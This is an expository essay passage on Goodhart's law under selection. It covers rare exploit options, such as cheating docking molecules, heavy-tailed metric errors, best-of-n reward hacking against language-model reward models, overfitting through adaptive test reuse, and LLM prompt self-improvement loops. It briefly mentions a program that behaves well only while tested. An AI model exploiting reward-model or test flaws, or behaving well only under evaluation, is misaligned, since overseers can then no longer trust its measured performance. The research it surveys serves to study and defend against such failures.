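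Demski and Garrabrant add that a large and sufficiently rich space of options is bound to contain some that implement adversarial strategies. A random pool of computer programs could include one that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Such a program might count as an adversary in the narrow sense, even though the search that found it was blind.

### Two questions that separate the cases

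The narrow sense groups the supplier's shiny finish with its repeated submissions, and it can classify parts of a single training run differently depending on the model's goals. Two other questions are more useful for predicting the overstatement. The first is whether the error would change if someone measured the same option again on fresh data. The second is whether earlier scores or knowledge of the scoring rule affect which options the search produces next. A chooser can often answer both without knowing anyone's goals, although a supplier's private search may be hard to detect.

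| | Blind selection (the score does not affect new options) | Directed search (the score affects new options) |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurement noise** (the error changes on fresh data) | A firm keeps the best of 100 equally good web pages | An analyst adjusts a sales forecast again and again to fit the same month of sales |
| **Metric fault** (the error stays the same) | A random pool of ten million pages happens to contain a fake virus warning | An evolutionary algorithm, a model in training or a supplier homes in on what the metric overrates |

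The sales forecast is the least obvious entry. One month's sales include chance events, such as a large order that won't recur. Each adjustment can fit the forecast more closely to those events, which raises its apparent accuracy but may not improve its accuracy for other months. This error is noise, because another month would bring different chance events. It looks like a fault in the metric because it stays fixed for as long as the analyst reuses the same month.

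The supplier that resubmits one part until it passes belongs with the hundred web pages, because the same part eventually passes by luck. Many real cases fall into several cells.

From here on, "adversarial Goodhart" refers only to the combination of a metric fault and a directed search that homes in on it, whether or not anything involved has aims. "Regressional Goodhart" keeps Garrabrant's definition, under which the gap between score and goal can come from noise or from a fault. This broad sense of "adversarial" covers both a mindless algorithm and a supplier that can plan around the next test, so an agent needs separate mention where its aims make a difference. A directed search on a faulty metric does not always end in an exploit, as AlphaEvolve's genuine improvements show.

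## Blind selection from a large pool that contains rare metric faults

Suppose one in every 10,000 pages that the firm's language model writes displays a fake virus warning, and such a page gets more clicks than any honest one. Selection is blind, so nothing steers the model towards writing these warnings. A test of 100 pages has a 1% chance of including one, and a test of 10,000 pages has a 63% chance. A firm that tests 100,000 pages will almost certainly publish a fake virus warning.

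### When rare exploits start to win

This is a mixture model, because the pool mixes two kinds of option. A share e of the options are exploits that outscore everything else, and the rest are ordinary. One draw is ordinary with probability 1 − e, so all n draws are ordinary with probability (1 − e)^n. If even one is an exploit, it wins:

chance that an exploit wins = 1 − (1 − e)^n

In a small pool this chance is roughly n × e, so doubling the number of options roughly doubles the risk. The chance reaches 63% when n = 1/e and 95% when n = 3/e.

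To see the effect on true value, suppose that the metric measures ordinary options perfectly, that their true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, and that an exploit is worth no more than the average option. With one exploit in 10,000, the results are:

| Options tried (n) | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's expected true value, in standard deviations above average |
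|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The expected true value peaks at about 900 options, where an exploit is selected less than one time in ten. Beyond that, the growing risk of selecting an exploit outweighs the slow improvement in the best ordinary option. If exploits did actual harm, the peak would come with fewer options.

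A chooser would have trouble noticing the change from a few trials. Noise inflates almost every winner's score a little, but here the winner's score is either accurate or far too high. A firm that ran five tests of 1,000 pages each would have about a 60% chance of never seeing a virus warning win.

### Docking a billion molecules

Drug chemists choose from pools large enough for this to matter. They often want a small molecule that binds to a particular protein, and they can search for one by computer using a technique called docking. A docking program takes a three-dimensional model of the protein, places a model of the molecule in one of its pockets in many positions and shapes, estimates how well each arrangement fits, and scores the molecule by its best fit. The goal is a molecule that binds in the laboratory, but the program approximates much of the physics. It repeats the same approximations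 on every run, so its errors are metric faults.

Chemists once had to choose among the roughly 3.5 million molecules that suppliers kept in stock. Since 2016, suppliers have also offered make-on-demand libraries, which list molecules that nobody has made but that the supplier could readily make. By 2023, these libraries held over 29 billion molecules. Taking the molecules with the best docking scores from such a library is blind selection, because the list exists before the docking starts.

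In 2023, Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, measured how the best docking scores change as such a library grows. The group docked 344 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, and well over a billion each against the sigma-2 receptor and a serotonin receptor. For sigma-2, the program tried about 800,000 arrangements of each molecule and took 740,000 hours of processor time. The group then drew random subsets from each full set, roughly tripling the size at each step from 100,000 molecules to over a billion. They drew 30 subsets of each size and recorded the scores of the best 5,000 molecules in each.

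Each tenfold increase in size improved these scores by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of levelling off. The top molecule's score improved faster, which widened its lead over the rest in the larger subsets.

The chemists inspected the molecules at the very top and found that they benefited from flaws in the scoring rather than fitting the protein unusually well. Those docked against the D4 receptor had strained shapes that a real molecule would resist. Some docked against sigma-2 received too small a penalty for shedding the water around them. Others had the wrong electrical charges or were the wrong tautomer, a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place. When the group docked 1.3 billion molecules against sigma-2, over 98% of the top 100 were the wrong tautomer. Such errors almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

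The group distinguishes these rare "cheating" molecules, which are concentrated at the top of the ranking, from the much more common molecules that score somewhat better than they should because every docking score is approximate. These smaller errors occur throughout the ranking. They are metric faults too, but under selection they behave much like normally distributed noise, inflating the top scores without making them useless.

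The chemists give a simple example of why library size matters. If 0.001% of molecules are cheaters, a library of a million contains 10 of them, and a laboratory that makes and tests the top 100 molecules will waste a tenth of its tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000 cheaters, more than enough to take all 100 places. Cheaters fill every place once the library reaches ten million molecules.

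Chemists can repair a fault in a scoring program only after someone has found it. They usually check a program on known binders and on decoys, which are similar molecules that they presume not to bind. One such check for the serotonin receptor used 47 binders and 2,050 decoys, far too few to catch an error that affects one molecule in 100,000. The faults also differ between proteins and between programs. Liessmann, Eisenhuth and colleagues (2025), in *Cache*, found that the scoring in the program RosettaLigand favoured molecules with nitrogen-rich rings, though their search was evolutionary, not blind.

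### Two ways to keep the cheaters out

Shoichet's group proposed taking fewer molecules from the very top. Earlier laboratory tests on two of the receptors had shown that the hit rate, the share of tested molecules that bind, rises with the docking score and then levels off. In a library of a billion, the top million molecules may all score on this plateau, so a chemist gives up little by choosing number 500,000 over number 5. The group divided the top million into five bands by rank (1–100, 101–1,000 and so on by factors of ten) and took 20 molecules from each.

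If 10,000 cheaters held exactly the top 10,000 places, this would waste 60 of the 100 tests instead of all of them. In the group's simulations, where the scores of cheaters and ordinary molecules overlapped, spreading the choice this way when libraries were large cut the share of cheaters among the chosen molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

The other remedy is to rescore the top molecules with a program that works differently. A cheater ranks high because of a flaw in one program, and another program probably doesn't have the same flaw. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this on AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) describes the work in detail. The researchers took more than 1,400 molecules they had already picked by docking and tested in the laboratory, and rescored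 them with a method that treats the surrounding water differently. When they plotted the two scores against each other, most of the true binders formed a cluster. Of the 268 molecules outside the cluster, 262 had shown no activity even at a high concentration.

That comparison used known results, so the researchers also tested predictions. They chose 128 untested molecules with very high docking scores, including 39 that the second method had flagged as likely cheaters. None of the 39 detectably inhibited the enzyme, while 51 of the other 89 did. The second score therefore carried information that the first lacked, but because the 128 were a deliberate mixture, the result doesn't show how common cheaters are among top scorers.

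More computation did not always give a better filter. One slower method caught at most 24 of the 39 cheaters and flagged nine true binders. Another, which calculates binding energy in much more detail, caught 37 and flagged no true binders. In *Shape-Based Virtual Screening of a Billion-Compound Library Identifies Mycobacterial Lipoamide Dehydrogenase Inhibitors*, the researchers had tested 88 molecules and found six that worked. The docking score could not pick out the six, but the same kind of energy calculation ranked them all in the top 12. *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations* recommends routinely rescoring with an independent method.

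In the mixture model, if one molecule in 100,000 is a cheater and a second scoring method misses about one cheater in 20, then about one molecule in two million gets past both. A cheater is then likely to win once the library reaches about two million molecules, rather than 100,000. A larger library can still exceed that limit, and the second score would help less against cheaters that exploit an approximation common to both programs.

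### Larger libraries also find better molecules

Laboratory tests on the enzyme AmpC suggest that chemists should not go back to smaller libraries, despite the growing number of cheaters in larger ones. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares a search that docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC with an earlier search of 99 million. Researchers tested 1,521 molecules from the larger search and 44 from the earlier one. The larger search had twice the hit rate, and it found more potent molecules and a wider variety of chemical structures.

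*Virtual screening. Validated*, a commentary on the work, reports hit rates of 22.4% for the larger search and 11.4% for the smaller one. It also reports that when 44 molecules from each search were compared, the larger search's rate was 47.7%. But the smaller search's rate is based on only five hits, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. The researchers found that hit rates became stable only after several hundred tests. The evidence that high scores were useful is stronger, because within the larger search the hit rate rose steadily with the docking score.

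The same search also supplied the 268 molecules outside the cluster, so nearly a fifth of the tested molecules probably scored well because of a fault in the metric. More selection increased the number of these exploits, but it also seems to have produced better genuine finds than the earlier, smaller search.

The results for another protein are less clear. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues, 2026) compared a library of 7 million molecules with one of 2.6 billion. The hit rate was 17% for both, but the best molecules from the larger library bound from 4 to over 14 times as strongly as the best from the smaller one. The chemists tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, and the two searches used different structures of the receptor, so library size may not explain the whole difference. They also removed molecules with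 strained shapes before choosing, which prevented one of the faults that Shoichet's group had found in 2023.

Libraries are now approaching a trillion molecules. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* estimates that 5,000 processors could search a library of that size in less than a month if chemical similarity is used to choose which small part of it to dock. The researchers report substantially higher laboratory hit rates when they stop this search early. They suggest that molecules from large chemical families, which the search finds first, are better prospects.

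### How fast the largest error grows

The mixture model treats exploits as a separate kind of option, but many metrics have errors of every size. The growth of the largest error then depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly large errors become rare. With normal tails, the largest error grows slowly, like √(2 ln n), as described earlier. In a power-law distribution, the chance that an error exceeds x falls like 1/x^a, where a is the tail exponent. Setting this chance equal to 1/n gives x = n^(1/a), so with an exponent of 2 the largest error grows like the square root of n.

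For each n, the table gives the error size that one in n errors exceeds. Sizes are in standard deviations for the normal distribution, multiples of the average error for the exponential, and multiples of the smallest possible error for the power law, so only the growth down each column can be compared across distributions.

| Options tried (n) | Normal | Exponential | Power law with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
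| 100 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

Going from a thousand options to a million makes the largest normally distributed error about 1.5 times as large and the largest power-law error about 32 times as large. In both cases, the options are generated without feedback from the scores.

The calculation also treats noise and metric faults alike. Suppose the firm ranks its pages by revenue per visitor, and a few customers place very large orders. A page that happens to get one of these customers will have a greatly inflated score, which a repeat of the test would probably not reproduce. This inflation is noise, but as the number of pages increases, it could easily grow faster than a metric fault whose size is normally distributed across pages. The common claim that metric faults outgrow noise therefore holds for blind selection when the faults have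 the heavier tail, as the cheating molecules do, but not in general.

Some error distributions have tails heavier than an exponential but lighter than a power law. If the chance that an error exceeds x falls like e^(−√x), for example, the largest of n errors grows like (ln n)², from about 48 at a thousand options to 191 at a million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of such tails, the score that best-of-n reaches grows no faster than a power of ln n. This limits how inflated the winning score can be, but it doesn't guarantee that the winning option is good.

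### When the top scorers are no better than average

Suppose that option A is worth 3 units more than option B, and that a chooser accepts anything above a pass mark. To pass, B needs an error 3 units larger than A does. How much harder that is depends on the tail:

- With normal errors that have a standard deviation of one, and a pass mark 10 units above B's true value, A is over a hundred billion times as likely to pass. Its advantage keeps growing as the pass mark rises.
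- With exponential errors that average one unit, A is about 20 times as likely to pass, however high the pass mark.
- With power-law errors that have an exponent of 2, and a pass mark 1,000 units above B's true value, A is only 0.6% more likely to pass. Its advantage shrinks towards nothing as the pass mark rises.

In the power-law case, an option needs an enormous error to pass, so being 3 units better hardly helps. The options that pass are therefore almost a random sample of the pool.

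*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for a metric that is the sum of the goal and an independent error. If the error's tail is heavier than exponential and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's, the expected true value of the options that pass falls back to the average of the whole pool as the pass mark rises. This effect, called catastrophic Goodhart, can happen with the e^(−√x) tail as well as with power laws. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

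El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, track how the expected true value changes as selection becomes stricter, when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the expected true value rises and then levels off. With power-law errors, it rises at first, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5, the average without any selection.

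The drop occurs even when the errors are usually tiny. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, the standard deviation of the error is 1/256 of the goal's, so the correlation between metric and goal across the whole pool is about 0.99999. By their rough rule for errors with thick tails, a chooser should keep at least the top 14% of options when the correlation is 0.99, and would need a correlation of 0.99995 to safely keep only the top 1%. A metric can therefore look almost perfect in a check on ordinary options, but that check gives no assurance about the highest-scoring option.

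The tail of the true values also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if true values have a heavier power-law tail than the errors, the metric becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring options, because an extreme score then usually reflects an extreme true value. Deng and colleagues saw the same pattern in online experiments.

If the error has a heavier tail than the goal, the damage may appear only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where both tails follow power laws, the metric became negatively correlated with the goal among the selected options only when the chooser kept about one option in four million.

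### When the error depends on the goal

These results assume that the error is independent of the goal, so that a bad option is as likely as a good one to get a large positive error. This assumption is often false. For example, a fake virus warning makes a page bad and also causes the metric to overrate it.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real metrics seem to violate the assumption, and they give an example of how much this matters. In it, true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The metric is exact for options worth less than −1 or more than 1, but for those in between it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true value, and neither the values nor the errors have a heavy tail. Yet a very high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an exceptional option. Almost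 every option that passes is worth less than 1, however high the pass mark is.

If the worst options have the heaviest error tails, the selected option can be worse on average than one picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the selected option's expected true value falls without limit as selection becomes stricter, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value.

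In 2025, Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. In their "benign" case, where both are normal, correlation between them affects only how fast the expected true value rises. In their second case, the error has a power-law tail and the largest errors tend to go to the options with the lowest true values. The expected true value of the selected options then falls towards zero, the worst possible value, even though the pool's average is one. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a large error is then an even stronger sign of a low true value.

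Normal tails can also produce a turning point when right and wrong answers have different errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with a definite answer, where the scores of correct and incorrect answers each follow a normal distribution. If correct answers have the higher average score but incorrect ones vary more, best-of-n first becomes more accurate and then less. The highest score among n correct answers is about their average plus √(2 ln n) of their standard deviations, and the same holds for incorrect answers. Setting the two equal gives the approximate number of answers at which the incorrect ones catch up:

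n = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones. If the standard deviation of the incorrect answers' scores is 0.25 points larger, the best incorrect score should match the best correct score at about 3,000 draws. If it is 0.2 points larger, this happens at about 270,000. A chooser who slightly underestimates the difference in spread can therefore greatly overestimate how many draws are safe.

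### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models to see which kind of tail their errors have. They could not observe the errors directly, so they studied the scores, reasoning that a light tail in the scores strongly suggests a light tail in the errors. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with both models, and 16,000 short texts generated by a chatbot with the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were approximately normally distributed for the chatbot's texts and for the random sequences under the smaller model. Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous.

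Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also used an optimization program to search for sequences with very high scores. The best sequence it found scored only modestly higher than ordinary text, and the chatbot would almost never have produced it.

These results are evidence against a heavy tail in the range that Kwa and colleagues could observe, but they do not rule out rare exploits. If one text in a million were an exploit, a sample of 16,000 would miss it about 98% of the time, just as the cheating molecules had little effect in libraries of a million. Kwa and colleagues note that they searched only part of the space of possible texts. Other experiments had already shown reward models failing under optimization, which independent errors with light tails would not explain. They think the errors most likely depend on true quality.

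The tail can also differ between uses of the same reward model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) measures the tail separately for each prompt, which suggests that a pool size that is safe for one prompt may be too large for another. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking the tail before deployment, but this requires independently verifying the answers' true quality.

### How many turning points best-of-n can have

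Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed best-of-n without assuming any particular tail. They replaced each score with its percentile in the pool, which doesn't change the winner because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. The winner's expected true value then depends only on n and the average true value at each percentile. With one draw, every percentile counts equally, but as n grows, the winner tends to come from higher percentiles, so the true value there counts for more.

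The researchers prove that as n increases, the expected true value changes direction at most once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call a rise followed by a fall reward hacking, and the point where the value starts to fall the hacking threshold.

A simple case shows how the threshold arises. Suppose that an option's true value equals its percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the top share e are worthless exploits. The expected true value of the winner is

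n ÷ (n + 1) × (1 − e)^(n + 1)

The first part rises towards 1 as n grows, and the second falls towards zero. Their product is highest when n is about 1/√e. With one exploit in 10,000, the threshold is about 100 options. It was about 900 when true values followed a normal distribution, because exceptional options were then worth much more, which justified taking a greater risk to find them.

The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues call "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" allows four patterns, including steady improvement, so true value need not eventually fall. The theorem is too general as stated. It covers any true value that is never negative and has an upper limit, but for some of these the expected true value changes direction twice as the number of draws grows. Suppose that options between the 70th and 90th percentiles by score are good, those above them are worthless exploits, and the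 top 0.01% are good again. The chance of choosing a good option is 20% with one draw, 42% with five, 1% with 100 and 63% with 10,000. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if the average true value rises to a single peak and then falls as the score increases.

The way to find the best n depends on how many times the true value changes direction as n grows. If it turns only once, a chooser can increase n until the true value starts to fall and then stop. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the hacking threshold from a sample of options with known true values. The sample must be large enough to contain the exploits. If one option in 10,000 is an exploit, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 90% of the time, and more selection will then appear to be always better.

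## Repeated improvement against the same finite test

Suppose the firm also wants to predict which new customers will stay. It has a language model write a prediction rule, scores the rule on the records of 1,000 past customers, and asks for a better version based on the score. It repeats this every day with the same 1,000 records. This is a directed search, because each new rule depends on earlier scores. But the error is measurement noise, as with the sales forecast adjusted repeatedly to fit one month. A rule may fit chance patterns in these 1,000 records, such as an unusually high number of loyal customers who signed up on a Tuesday.

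Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, meaning that earlier results on a dataset influence what the analyst tries on it next. The error can grow much faster than under blind selection. People usually expect such fast growth from adversarial effects, but more test data still shrinks this error, so fast growth doesn't imply resistance to more data.

### How fast the error can grow

Let k be the number of options and n the number of test items. Consider predictors that answer yes-or-no questions at random, so that their true accuracy is 50%. A test score then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. If all the predictors exist before anyone sees a score, the best of them lies about √(2 ln k) standard deviations too high, as in the normal model for blind selection:

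overstatement of the best of k fixed guesses ≈ √(ln k ÷ (2n))

Someone who can use each score to choose the next submission can distort the result far more. Suppose a person submits guesses for 1,000 yes-or-no questions, changes one guess, and submits the list again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. Because the scores are exact, the person learns one answer from each change. After 1,000 such changes, they have a perfect list of answers for this test that is useless on any other.

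Combining random guesses by majority vote produces a larger overstatement from the first few hundred scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that k submissions combined this way can produce an overstatement of order √(k/n), where n is the number of test examples.

### The majority vote

If 100 predictors guess at random on a test of 1,000 two-choice items, their scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and about half of them score slightly below 50%. Reversing every answer of those predictors puts them above 50% by the same margin. The 100 predictors then average about 51.3% on the test.

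The 100 predictors then vote on each question. On average 51.3 of the votes are right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is right when more than 50 votes are, which happens about 60% of the time because 50 is only a quarter of a standard deviation below the average. The best single predictor scores about 54%. On new questions the vote is right half the time, because the reversals depended only on the old questions.

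| Test items (n) | Predictors (k) | Best single predictor | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 55% | 69% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 50.4% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 400 | 50.5% | 52.0% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 60% | 50% |

The vote combines the chance advantages of all k predictors, whereas the best single predictor benefits only from its own. The expected surplus of right votes over wrong ones grows in proportion to k, but the random spread of the votes grows only like √k. While the vote's overstatement is small, it is about a third of √(k/n).

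All the predictors existed beforehand, so only the vote depends on earlier scores. A single round of adaptation is therefore enough to inflate the score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) make this point in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* with a similar example. An analyst measures d attributes that are pure noise on n samples, reverses the sign of those with a negative average, and combines them all with equal weight. The combination's true average is zero, but its expected measured value is √(2d/(πn)).

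With 100 times as many items, the overstatement falls to about a tenth of its size. The search can restore it only by trying 100 times as many predictors (last row of the table). To keep the overstatement within one percentage point, the best single predictor needs about 19,000 items when k is 100 and 25,000 when k is 400, while the vote needs about 100,000 and 400,000 items respectively. This fits the general result of Dwork and colleagues that the required number of items grows with the logarithm of the number of fixed questions, but in direct proportion to the number of adaptive questions if the analyst sees ordinary averages. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling program that scored five times the baseline by placing only 3 of 300 transactions. More items would not have helped against that program.

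An analyst can make the same mistake in good faith. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training items, 10,000 checking items, and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the answers. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the answers in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. Although every attribute had passed a check on separate data, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets and 50% on new data. The checking items no longer provided an independent test because the analyst had used them to choose the attributes.

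### Revealing less with each score

Because the search relies on exact scores, whoever runs the test can slow it down by revealing less. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls what the analyst learns from the checking data. If a result is about the same on the training and checking data, the analyst receives only the training value. If the two differ noticeably, the analyst receives the checking value with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the simulation with useless attributes, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When 20 of the attributes were informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

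Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for contests with a public ranking. It reveals a new score only if a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A competitor who changes one answer at a time learns nothing, because a single answer changes the score by less than the margin. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n test examples, the error of the best revealed score is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), a bound that grows only slowly with k. In a simulated majority-vote attack on 4,000 test labels, exact scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true values.

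*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the Ladder method and reduces its error from order n^(−1/3) to order n^(−0.4). *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that lets competitors severely overfit the Ladder's ranking when the test has few items.

### What happened in machine-learning competitions

Competition sites such as Kaggle offer a partial check on whether real searches come near the worst case. Competitors submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data in a public ranking. The organisers use the other part only once, for the final ranking, so the difference between the two scores shows how much the public score overstated performance.

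Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams and 3,600 public test items. They found little overfitting. The top 50 submissions did slightly better on the final data than on the public data, a difference that chance could explain. A majority vote built from 1,785 random yes-or-no predictors would score about 71% on 3,600 items. But the average team made only nine submissions, and a vote of nine would gain less than two points. Blum and Hardt also suggest that competitors who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

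Deliberately tuning to the public score gives worse results. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Higgs boson detection contest with nearly 2,000 participants, in which the team leading the public ranking had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score and finished eighth.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. In *MS MARCO* (2021), the top entry on a search engine benchmark's 5,793 public queries came third or fourth on average on 45 new ones. Ranks vary widely with so few queries, and the leader of any noisy ranking tends to drop on a second test even without adaptation to the first. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots contests with large gaps between public and final scores, but half of them were chosen because their gaps were the largest.

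ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems solve visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 secret tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The more realistic risk is that developers gradually keep whatever changes happened to help on those tasks, not that they work out the answers from the scores. That many exact scores could be far more than enough to reveal every answer if the tasks were yes-or-no questions, but the puzzles have so many possible answers that random guesses would reveal almost nothing.

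### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Automated loops combine frequent feedback with very small tests. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops in which a language model improves its own instruction for doing a task. Most of their experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

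In each of 20 generations, the model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same throughout, and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items.

Their model of the error extends the normal model for blind selection. All four versions compete with the same current instruction on the same items. If that instruction happened to do badly on those items, all four measured gains are too large by the same amount. A shared error doesn't affect which version wins, so only the versions' individual errors favour the winner. For a fresh selection set, the expected overstatement of the best version's gain is:

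1.03 × noise variance ÷ √(true variance + noise variance)

The number 1.03 is the expected highest of four draws from a standard normal distribution. The noise variance covers only the individual errors, and the true variance measures how much the versions really differ. If both standard deviations are 7 percentage points with 16 items, the overstatement is about 5 points. With 256 items, the noise standard deviation is a quarter as large, and the overstatement falls to about 0.4 points.

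The formula describes the best version whether or not the loop adopts it. Adopting it increases the bias if most changes are harmful. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The change looks like an improvement only if its error exceeds 5 points, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 7.6 points, so the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points while accuracy falls by 5.

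Most changes were harmful. In separate runs where the researchers scored every version on the held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of versions improved on the current one. The researchers then repeatedly split the held-out items, choosing a winner on one part and measuring it on the other. When they chose using 16 items, the winner's true lead over the average version was 1% to 51% of its lead on those items. The normal model predicted this share with an average error of 6.4 percentage points. Using the actual distribution of the versions' effects, which included occasional very harmful ones, reduced the error to 3.4 points.

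The model also predicted well on average in loops that actually used small selection sets. For changes adopted in the first generation, the gain was overstated by 9.1 points with 16 items, compared with a predicted 9.0. The overstatement was 3.2 points with 64 items (predicted 3.8) and 0.1 with 256 items (predicted 1.3). Some individual predictions were several points off, and the researchers planned this comparison only after the runs.

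### The pre-registered results

Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before the main study, which used new held-out items and ran each loop eight times. They took the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives averages in percentage points. The overstatement, which Hu and Tang call inflation, is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

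| Model and task | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four cases and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. Sixteen times as many items cut the overstatement by a factor of 4 to 13. In the model of a single choice, the factor is 4 if the options are equally good and approaches 16 if they differ greatly, so the overstatement looks like the effect of ordinary noise.

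They are also well below the worst case. A loop tries about 80 versions in all. If 80 instructions each had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors on 16 items, the best would score nearly 30 points too high, even without adaptation. Real versions differ in quality and give many of the same answers, so luck inflates the best score less.

The other hypotheses had less support. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce larger true gains, which happened on TREC but not detectably on GSM8K. In preliminary runs on Banking77, the loop with 16 items seemed to make the model worse, but this did not replicate. Accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start, within the range of chance, while the score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points. The last two hypotheses concerned stricter rules for adopting a change.

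### Stricter rules for adopting a change

Requiring more than a higher score before adopting a change could protect a loop. Hu and Tang tested a calibrated rule, which uses earlier runs to estimate how good a typical change is and discounts the measured gain accordingly. Another rule they tested picks the best version on half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.

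Neither the calibrated rule nor the split rule did better than adopting every apparent improvement. With 16 items, the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points lower on average and the split rule 1.6 points lower, though chance could explain both differences. A standard significance test, included for comparison, did much worse. On TREC it reduced the true gain by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one, because with 16 items almost no change could pass the test.

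Yet the calibrated rule worked when the researchers replayed single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, adopting every apparent improvement lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision on average. The calibrated rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it adopted changes in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. Reusing the same items over a whole run seems to remove this advantage.

### Lock-in

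Hu and Tang propose an explanation they call lock-in, in which a lucky instruction becomes hard to replace. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but gets 12 of the 16 selection items right, or 75%. A better version with a true accuracy of 69% gets 11 right and loses. Unless later versions share the current instruction's luck, they must improve by enough to overcome it. Lock-in could limit the growth of the error, but it would also keep an instruction that the loop chose partly by luck.

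The measurements fit this account. For changes adopted after an earlier success, 16-item tests overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 under the model for fresh items. The total overstatement, relative to the starting instruction's own error, kept growing but more slowly, averaging 7.6 points in the first three generations, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten.

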